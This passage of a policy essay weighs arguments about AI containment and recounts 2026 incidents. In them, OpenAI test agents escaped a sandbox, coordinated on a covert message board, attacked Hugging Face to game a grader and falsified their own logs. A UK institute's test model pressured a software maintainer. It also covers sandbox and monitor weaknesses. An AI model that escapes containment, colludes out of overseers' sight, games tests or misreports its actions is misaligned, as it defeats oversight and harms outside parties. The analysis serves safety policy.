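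Bostrom's popular version was less balanced. In a TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he allowed that a box might make the job a little easier, but pointed out that human hackers find bugs all the time and that employees regularly give their account details to callers claiming to be from the IT department. He said of a superintelligence, "Sooner or later, it will out." He proposed building one that shares human values, so that it would be safe even after it escaped. In an interview reposted as Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said that limits could be useful in the early stages, but that nobody could expect to keep a superintelligence locked up "even for a short time". Someone who knew only the talk could easily conclude that containment was hardly worth the trouble.

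Yudkowsky is more pessimistic still. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he posted in 2022, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century. That person could study the design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky thinks people understand their own minds about as badly as that person understood physics, so a superintelligence could manipulate them by a method that would make no sense to them even if they saw the plan. He concludes that boxing can work only on "relatively weak AGIs".

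Yudkowsky would not be satisfied with a perfect box either, because a system too restricted to do anything powerful cannot stop somebody else from building a dangerous one a few months later. This objection is separate from the claim that containers leak, and it applies equally to a well-behaved but weak system. He accepts the premises about containment but not the hopeful conclusion usually drawn from them, that working on a system's aims will save humanity, because he believes researchers are not on course to solve alignment in time. He and MIRI now want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

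### From a future failure to today's budget

Whether an AI container is worth building depends on which systems it has to hold and for how long. Security engineers rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with tools. Every safe can be opened eventually, but shops still buy them because most burglars have limited skill and time.

Suppose a company's agents would exceed their permissions 200 times a year without a sandbox, at an average cost of $100,000 each time. A sandbox that prevents 95% of these incidents saves $19 million a year. If it costs $5 million a year to run, it is worth buying now even if it will be useless against a superintelligence that arrives in 2035. The argument about superintelligence affects only how long the company can rely on the sandbox.

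A defender of the argument could reply that AI will pass too quickly through the stage where containment is useful. In his talk, Bostrom expected AI to go from the level of a "village idiot" to beyond the greatest physicists almost at once. If progress were that sudden, a container designed for weak systems would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished. Yudkowsky also expects fast gains that could break many safeguards at the same time. But there have already been years in which models could do real damage but could not take over the world, and there has been plenty of need for containment in that time. This stage may not last much longer, and as models get better at finding software flaws, developers will need better containers just to maintain the current level of security. These are reasons to spend more on containment while it can still work.

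The claim that an AI will talk its way out has less evidence than its popularity suggests. Chalmers pointed to experiments that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, in which one person played the AI and tried to persuade another to release it. Yudkowsky won some of these contests, but he kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what worked. The experiments show that a person who expects to refuse can change their mind, but not how often a trained operator would, or whether a system that requires several people to approve a release would fail in the same way. A superintelligence would probably be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. For weaker systems, the sensible response is to ensure that no single operator can open the container.

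Some critics thought Bostrom had overlooked the off switch. The reviewer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, suggested shutting down the power station if necessary. Bostrom answered in the talk that people might depend on the system too much to turn it off, and that a superintelligence would anticipate the attempt. In a 2026 memo, MIRI warns that agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, in which case nobody could simply shut them down.

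Operators can shut a system down only if they know where it is running and it has no copies elsewhere. A large part of containment is keeping the system in one known place. So if operators may soon lose the ability to shut systems down, that is a reason to stop agents from copying themselves or obtaining their own computers now, not a reason to neglect containment.

The last link also assumes that people can get the aims right. Chalmers warned that even good values might not survive as systems designed more capable successors, and that a crisis could force somebody to build a successor before its values were ready. If containment and work on aims are both unreliable, it is risky to give up either. Work on aims also needs containment. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can align a dangerous system by running it and waiting to see whether it kills its operators, so the training has to start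 with systems too weak to kill them. Researchers also have to keep a model under test from editing its own records or looking up the answers, or they will learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

### When false comfort is a real cost

For today's systems, the most useful part of the argument is its warning that a container can give false comfort and lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A sandbox might reduce the chance that a dangerous test causes an outside incident from 10% to 2%. If a company then feels safe enough to run ten times as many of these tests, it should expect twice as many incidents as before, even though the sandbox works as designed. Incidents fall only if it runs fewer than five times as many tests.

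People may also keep trusting a safeguard after the facts that justified their trust have changed. A team may test a sandbox against one model and then put a much stronger model in it. Managers may assume that an air gap is secure because the network cable is unplugged, though Bostrom's example of the radio signals suggests that it may not be. Danaher adds that developers who keep hitting tripwires may grow impatient and weaken them, leaving the project with a reputation for having a safeguard that no longer protects it.

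None of these problems requires a superintelligence, and a company can deal with them without diverting its security budget to alignment. It can retest the container whenever the model improves, pay outsiders to attack the container, and record which attackers the container has failed to stop. A container gives false comfort only when people believe it is stronger than it is. Alignment can give false comfort too, since a developer who thinks a model has good aims because it behaved well in tests might remove restrictions that were still needed.

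False comfort matters most when policymakers treat containment as sufficient. A government might let a company develop systems that could defeat the company's security because the company promises to keep them in a secure data centre. The argument about superintelligence is directly relevant to whether the company could keep that promise. It supports refusing permission, or at least asking for evidence that the security works against such systems, but it does not support weakening the data centre's security.

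### Whether the argument displaced containment work

If the argument did any harm, it probably did so first by influencing what researchers chose to study. In informal discussions of AI safety, people who suggested boxing an AI were often told that nobody can box something smarter than themselves. A capable young researcher who heard that might well have chosen to work on alignment instead. But there were few dangerous systems to contain for most of the 2010s, and some researchers worried about advanced AI were writing requirements for containers by 2016. Researchers worried about takeover later built a programme for supervising models they do not trust. Nobody has identified an organisation that cut its containment budget because it expected a superintelligence to escape.

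The leading companies' safety frameworks offer a better test. In these documents, the companies say what they will do if their models reach certain dangerous levels of ability. If the argument had displaced containment, the frameworks should focus on the models' aims and contain little about security, or later versions should drop security as futile.

By contrast, people worried about loss of control helped put containment into Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy treated containment as its own category, covering dangers that come from merely possessing a powerful model. For example, a thief could steal a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, or a model could escape during internal use. For models one level more dangerous than those it had at the time, Anthropic promised security that criminals would be unlikely to defeat and that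 states could defeat only at significant expense.

Later versions used the word "security" more than "containment", and the commitments became stricter in some ways and weaker in others. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its higher standard to Claude Opus 4 and described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the model. Days earlier, it had revised the policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Version 3, in February 2026, separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Its reasons included competition and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standard without government help, but not a belief that no container could ever work.

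OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tighter security once a model reached, or seemed about to reach, a "high" level of risk, with measures such as giving fewer employees access and running the model only in restricted environments. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI kept security requirements for highly capable models and described safeguards against a misaligned model, including human oversight and the design of the surrounding system. But it moved autonomous replication, in which a model copies and sustains itself, from the dangers it formally tracked to a list of research topics. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

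Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set out levels of protection against the theft of its models. In February 2025 the company recommended a security level for each dangerous ability and added a plan for monitoring models that might deceive their operators. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of advanced models, where a model might undermine human control without being released to the public.

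These histories are evidence against the claim that fear of superintelligence led companies to neglect containment. All three companies included security from the start, and two of them later paid more attention to models that might work against their operators. Where companies weakened their promises, commercial rivalry and cost are better explanations than fear of superintelligence. However, a company could publish an excellent framework and still leave an ordinary test environment badly protected.

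The frameworks' most detailed security commitments concern outsiders who want to steal a model's parameters. They give less detail about containing agents, which already have passwords and network access from their operators. Some defences, such as limits on how much data can leave, help with both problems, but a company can secure a model's parameters and still let an agent that uses the model reach too much of the internet. Because the strictest measures begin only when a model crosses a high threshold, routine tests may depend on whatever sandbox the engineers happen to have.

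## The weak containment behind the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI relied on a sandbox of this kind in the summer of 2026, when it tested how well its models could hack. In the main test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on what went wrong that it ran the test without the safeguards it applies to customers' models, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Without those safeguards, it depended on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

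The intrusion involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### Nine weeks of decisions

The trouble began during training, weeks before the tests that ended in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. On 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the work continued. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July still didn't know about the board or see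 why it mattered that agents were communicating.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Better detection would not have helped, because the tool had flagged the activity and the responders had found its cause.

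Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the flaw they knew about and removed a login that many separate tests had shared. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

The restart is the hardest of these decisions to defend. OpenAI had repaired the service but done nothing about the agents, some of which ran on a model trained while the board and the internet access existed. The responders of 27 June had known about the board, but the leaders handling the incident in July did not. Minutes after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new board.

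The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the best account of the scale. Two of them work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, running their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories.

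The agents did this to cheat on a test, ExploitGym. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents involved had already worked out the answers by a shortcut, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

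OpenAI was slow to learn of its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led responders back to ExploitGym, and five and a half hours later they began stopping the runs. They made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model. On 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

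The incident was a loss of control in the milder sense, because the agents acted outside their operators' limits and OpenAI did not promptly stop them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers considered it the first real case of a scenario researchers had long feared, though the immediate harm was limited. The shutdown worked once OpenAI ordered it, so this was not the severe kind of loss of control, in which nobody can regain it. But for six days OpenAI had an incorrect report that the shutdown was complete.

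Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked there for a total of six days, took no payment and saw more than a thousand complete transcripts. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they did not think it had made any undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so there is good independent evidence about what the agents did but very little about why managers let them continue.

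### Four explanations

Commentators have blamed the intrusion on the models' aims, lapses in ordinary security, commercial deadlines and the beliefs of the people who run AI companies. Only the last explanation would support the claim that long-chain arguments make safety policy worse.

Many people who work on AI safety, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, read the intrusion mainly as a failure of alignment. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigation, which found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such attempts became more common as training went on.

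The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognised a limit and crossed it. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. A few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

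OpenAI at first regarded the incident mainly as a security problem, but it changed its mind. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the intrusion a major warning shot that could be the last one people get.

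Misalignment explains why the agents attacked, but they were able to because their containment was weak. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that affects every leading system. A company that knows this and still builds a sandbox that works only if the agents behave well has made a security mistake. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. An aim that changes so much with the instructions is hardly the fixed, alien goal in the classic takeover argument, though this is little reassurance if someone can leave the instructions out.

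*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls for investigators to use the term "AI model hazards" to describe conventional safeguard failures that a company can be held accountable for. The report, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies the term to OpenAI, listing the ignored warning in May, the alert that staff overrode in June, the restart in July and the staggered shutdown. The list is accurate on the main points, but it links the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the 27 June alert. Wijk and colleagues counted them on the second board, which did not exist until 8 July.

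OpenAI's technical report supports this explanation. Separate tests shared a login. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The remedies it announced include standard computer security measures, such as giving each program as little access as possible and putting several independent barriers between agents and the internet.

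Security engineers assume that every system has unknown flaws, so they build a second barrier behind the first. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. That is some defence, but a weaker one because OpenAI had already seen agents get out by other means.

OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert would also have helped only if it had led someone to act, which did not happen on 27 June.

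**Commercial deadlines.** The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that release deadlines had overridden staff warnings. It fits this account that OpenAI resumed the tests in July two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI later fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes.

One difficulty with blaming a release deadline is that OpenAI did not plan to release the model that did most of the damage. But it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the same runs, and it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so a long halt to testing could hold up a product. OpenAI did accept delays after the incident, when it paused some training on models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays show that it would slow down after a public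 embarrassment, but they are little evidence of what managers were prepared to do on 6 July, before any embarrassment. The firing of three critics looks bad, but it doesn't show that a deadline determined any decision about the sandbox.

**Beliefs about rogue AI.** The boldest explanation appears in the newsletter Apperceptive, where Sam (2026) argues in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that many influential people at the leading AI companies came from communities where it was almost an article of faith that AI will surpass people and develop alien motives. In Sam's view, they build and test their systems on that assumption and so make it come true, though not necessarily on purpose. They then take an agent's attack on another company as confirmation. Sam rejects the two obvious explanations, that OpenAI was merely incompetent and that the machines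 are about to rise up.

Belief in AI existential risk could plausibly have contributed to the incident in at least one way. People who fear what future models could do have a reason to measure models' most dangerous abilities, and OpenAI removed the safeguards to do that. Without that fear, the ExploitGym run might not have happened. But a company doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to worry about hacking. Criminals and governments already hack, and anyone selling a model that might help them has a reason to find out how much it would help.

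The timing is also a problem for this route. OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that the message board began with models in training, so OpenAI cannot attribute everything to the special conditions of a hacking test. The earliest incidents, in May, involved a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, and nobody was trying to provoke dangerous behavior. The persistence and teamwork that made the agents so troublesome are also what customers want from an agent that works on long tasks, so there was a good commercial reason to train for them.

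The beliefs that Sam describes would more likely have led to the opposite mistakes. Somebody who expects AI systems to conspire against their operators would be alarmed to find that agents had set up a secret message board. Responders found such a board on 27 June and let the run continue, as if it were only a nuisance. A belief in rogue AI could still lead to neglect if managers decided that nothing can contain a superintelligence and stopped trying, but Sam cites no meeting, memo or budget showing that anyone at OpenAI did this.

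### What evidence could separate them

Most of these explanations can be true together. Poor alignment could explain why the agents looked for a way out, weak security why they found one, and pressure to keep testing why nobody stopped them. The dispute is about which of these OpenAI could most easily have changed and why it made the choices it did. Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence, but most would have to come from company records.

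| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment failed | Models trained without rewards for cheating stay within their limits in the same sandbox, on the same impossible tasks | Those models break out just as often |
| OpenAI neglected ordinary security | Earlier audits or staff requests identified the weaknesses, and managers declined to fix them | Independent engineers find that a careful company would have built the same sandbox and restarted the tests |
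| Deadlines overrode warnings | Messages from 5 to 7 July show managers restarting the tests to meet a release date | The people who restarted them had no deadline to meet, or had never received the warnings |
| Beliefs about rogue AI shaped practice | Planning documents reject stronger isolation as futile, or treat a breakout as a result worth having | Companies that do not hold those beliefs made the same choices for the same reasons |

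A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and California's attorney general has served a subpoena. They can demand records that the outside investigators never saw. The most useful would be the messages behind the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, because in both cases staff knew something was wrong and somebody chose to continue.

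So far, nobody has shown that reasoning about existential risk caused any of the containment decisions, or identified a security measure that OpenAI gave up to work on a more remote danger. The facts available by the end of May were already a reason to build a better sandbox, whatever one thought about extinction. If anything, decision-makers that summer seem to have taken too little notice of the old warnings about AI systems that collude and evade oversight.

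### The case for spending on control

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction. After the incident, they reconsidered some of their other views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they try to find a position between the safety researchers who see an alignment crisis and the security professionals who see carelessness. The essay appeared in September, as public alarm about AI was rising.

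They agree with the security professionals that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and they think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they deny that the security techniques of the last 30 years are enough on their own. Agents are becoming more capable, so the methods for containing and supervising them must improve too. Work on these methods is called AI control, and its aim is to keep agents from doing serious harm even if they are poorly aligned.

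They mainly recommend that additional money go to control before alignment. They want research into better methods, usable tools based on existing methods, and changes inside companies to make sure people use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that agents in a dangerous test try to break out, a 50% chance that they succeed if they try, and a 50% chance that nobody stops them in time. The risk of an outside incident is then 5%. Halving any of the three figures cuts that risk to 2.5%, so a company should begin with whichever is easiest to halve. For OpenAI, that was almost certainly the second or third. It could have extended its existing monitors to the tests, or told its staff to stop any run in which agents were communicating secretly. Nobody knows how to halve a model's tendency to cheat as reliably.

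This argument is about where to spend the next dollar, and the answer could change once companies have taken the cheap precautions. The three figures are also not independent. The monitors that OpenAI now relies on work because models write out their reasoning, often with surprising frankness. Many safety researchers expect future agents to learn to reason covertly. If they do, poor alignment will weaken monitoring as well as make breakouts more likely, and spending on alignment will help keep the controls working. Kapoor and Narayanan are only cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

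They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They add that they underestimated how fast AI could advance in a single field, such as hacking, because they underplayed how uneven its progress is.

People who argue against worrying about remote scenarios usually assume that developers will deal competently with the nearer ones. That assumption is itself a link in a chain of argument, an uncertain prediction about how organisations will behave, and these admissions show that it was false at OpenAI. This removes one of the more comfortable reasons for dismissing the takeover argument, though it does not make that argument correct.

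The incident still gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's general outlook, because the agents' misconduct became widely known while agents were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Richards and colleagues predicted roughly this when they wrote of checkpoints. But OpenAI had already gone past two private checkpoints, on 26 May and 27 June, before the public one, and such warnings help only if the people who see them have the authority to stop and are willing to use it.

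### Who answers for a "rogue" agent

OpenAI and many of its critics describe the agents as rogue, autonomous or misaligned. Nguyen and colleagues consider this language wrong and legally dangerous. They argue that a model's output results from human decisions. People at OpenAI chose the goals, limits and sandbox, and people decided to restart the tests. They warn that investigators who begin with the agents' behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

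The danger is easiest to see in a negligence case, where the court would usually ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable care to prevent it. Describing the intrusion as a machine unexpectedly breaking free makes the harm sound unforeseeable and OpenAI sound like another victim. An account that begins on 26 May would include the more than six weeks in which OpenAI knew its agents were escaping their limits, making the attack look like the predictable result of carrying on.

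Under a different legal rule, the same language could hurt the company. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous* proposes treating advanced AI like activities that courts call ultrahazardous, such as blasting with explosives. A company that engages in one generally has to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. An executive who insists that the agents were too clever for any reasonable precaution to stop would then be helping the claimant. The effect of the word "rogue" therefore depends on the law on AI agents, which is unsettled in most places.

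The more serious reply is that the agents' behaviour needs explaining even if OpenAI is fully responsible for it. No employee told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Most of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part and a few refused, though they all worked for the same company in the same kind of sandbox. A full account of the company's decisions would not explain why some refused and others did not.

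Facts about the agents can also strengthen the case against the company. Studying how the models behaved revealed that OpenAI had rewarded cheating during training, so its responsibility extends to decisions made before anyone built the test. A regulator who refused to discuss misalignment might write a rule about sandboxes but none about training.

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. That is fair, since OpenAI did eventually control them. But a court should also want to know how much harder the next generation will be to control, which depends partly on the properties of the models. At least a dozen more incidents involving OpenAI's agents have become known since July. In one, agents attacked a software repository, and in another they broke the rules by using an old wiki to communicate with each other.

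### A public institute made similar choices

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had no product to release. Yet when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, it ran the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and here too the model attacked outsiders. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

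Staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It did not attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. This difference between what a model says and what it does also weakens Thorstad's evidence about GPT-4o. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to say how much better they would behave outside a test.

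In this case, the institute had given the model internet access, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and failed. The institute's choice was in one way riskier, because it removed a barrier that OpenAI at least thought it had.

The most likely reason for the similarity is that public bodies and companies face the same trade-off in such tests. Every restriction that makes a test safer also makes its result less informative. An evaluator who leaves the safeguards on learns how well they work, but not what a thief could do with the model after removing them. A model without internet access may also do worse than it would in a real attack. Evaluators can reduce the problem with a convincing imitation of the internet, but building one is expensive, and some models can tell it from the real internet.

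The comparison weakens the claim that commercial pressure was necessary for mistakes like this. It doesn't rule out such pressure at OpenAI, where the restart needs a further explanation. It also doesn't rule out a role for the beliefs that Sam describes, because concern about catastrophic risk is part of the reason governments have set up institutes to test AI. The long argument may have contributed to both incidents in the limited sense that it created demand for tests of dangerous abilities. But it doesn't imply that those tests should be run without a secure container, and anyone who takes the argument seriously has an additional reason to insist on one.

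Impossible tasks may be another common cause. Tech Policy Press describes a different test at the institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers to an unsolvable benchmark. Without settling any question about superintelligence, evaluators can remove the impossible tasks they find and reward agents that report such tasks and stop.

### What OpenAI changed by November

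OpenAI's first reforms included new monitoring that increased the computing power it needed by about 20%, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company was also revising its Preparedness Framework because its next model, Astra, was close to a critical level of hacking ability. By the end of the month, OpenAI required monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model used tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

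Under the new rule, the staff needed a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they had needed a reason to stop one.

The reforms did not work immediately. In late September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that another agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. Two and a half hours is much shorter than the weeks that passed in the summer, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only about 25 minutes to go from obtaining its secret login details to sharing them with hundreds of others.

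OpenAI then rebuilt the environment in which it trains its most advanced models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. This time it found the holes by looking for them, which is good practice. The exercise also confirms part of the old argument about containers, since capable systems kept finding holes in one that experts had just strengthened.

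On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would send assessors to work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Wijk and colleagues arrived after the warnings with a narrow remit and could not examine management decisions. Assessors already inside the company when a warning arrives could do so, depending on what OpenAI agrees to let them see.

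Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of the new system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. The company had accepted that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company also has a central shutdown system that can halt the output of any model in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that stops the models if the system itself fails. A complete list of running models should prevent a repeat of 29 July, when OpenAI found one that it had missed. The shutdown system would not have made much difference on 27 June, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop a model. However,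 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

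## California's two attempts to regulate catastrophic AI risk

OpenAI adopted these rules voluntarily, after its agents attacked another company. Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required the largest developers to plan for such failures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026.

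Fear of extinction helped to get SB 1047 written. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But the case for either bill doesn't depend on the long argument, and a legislator could vote for either while thinking that extinction by AI is impossible. One bill covers disasters starting at $500 million in damage and the other at $1 billion, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires $1 trillion.

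### What each bill required

The main terms of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and of its successor, California Legislature's *SB 53*, compare as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some costly modifications of them | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
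| Harms defined | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI commits with little human oversight; comparably grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident involving help with such weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control |
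| Main duties | Write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
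| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat violations, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, says that most of it required companies to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. That description fits SB 53 even better. The rest of SB 1047 was more demanding, because a court could have decided that a company's policy was not good enough.

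SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. For a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $100 million, and up to $300 million for a repeat violation. The maximum in SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to follow all of its rules. Legislators reduced this maximum from $10 million in late amendments, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The same amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

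### Training computation as a stand-in for danger

Both bills rely on a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers would prefer to regulate models by their capabilities, but those are unknown until a model has been trained and tested. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use in advance because it has to obtain the chips. Officials can check the figure against records, and a high threshold exempts nearly every university and start-up. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

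The threshold works as a measure of danger only if more computation makes models more capable, more capable models are more dangerous, and nobody can reach the same ability with much less computation.

The link between computation and ability has held up well, since companies have continued to get better models by spending more on training. But a model's abilities also depend on the computation it uses while working on a task, which neither bill counts. Hundreds of agents working together for days can do things that one agent answering one question cannot, even when they all run on the same model.

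The link between ability and danger is weaker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models from one of the largest developers, the kind of company the threshold was meant to cover. But agents in OpenAI's later test were much less likely to attack when they had ChatGPT's instructions and software, although the training computation was the same. A small model trained on biological data could also be more dangerous than a large general one.

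The assumption that nobody can build an equally capable model with less computation has held up worst. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V3, that rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. Its published size and training data imply that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take an eighth of that in three years, and neither bill would cover the new model.

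Falling prices would have created another gap in SB 1047. If the cost of computation halved, the $140 million training run above would cost $70 million and no longer be covered, although the model would be just as capable. The bill would have let a state agency change the computation threshold starting in 2027. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

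The 2025 report by the governor's expert group treated training computation as a useful first filter that works best together with other measures. That seems right, since the threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies must examine their models but a poor test of whether a model is safe.

### The veto and the reply

Newsom vetoed the bill largely because of this weakness. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that he also objected to the bill applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive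 data.

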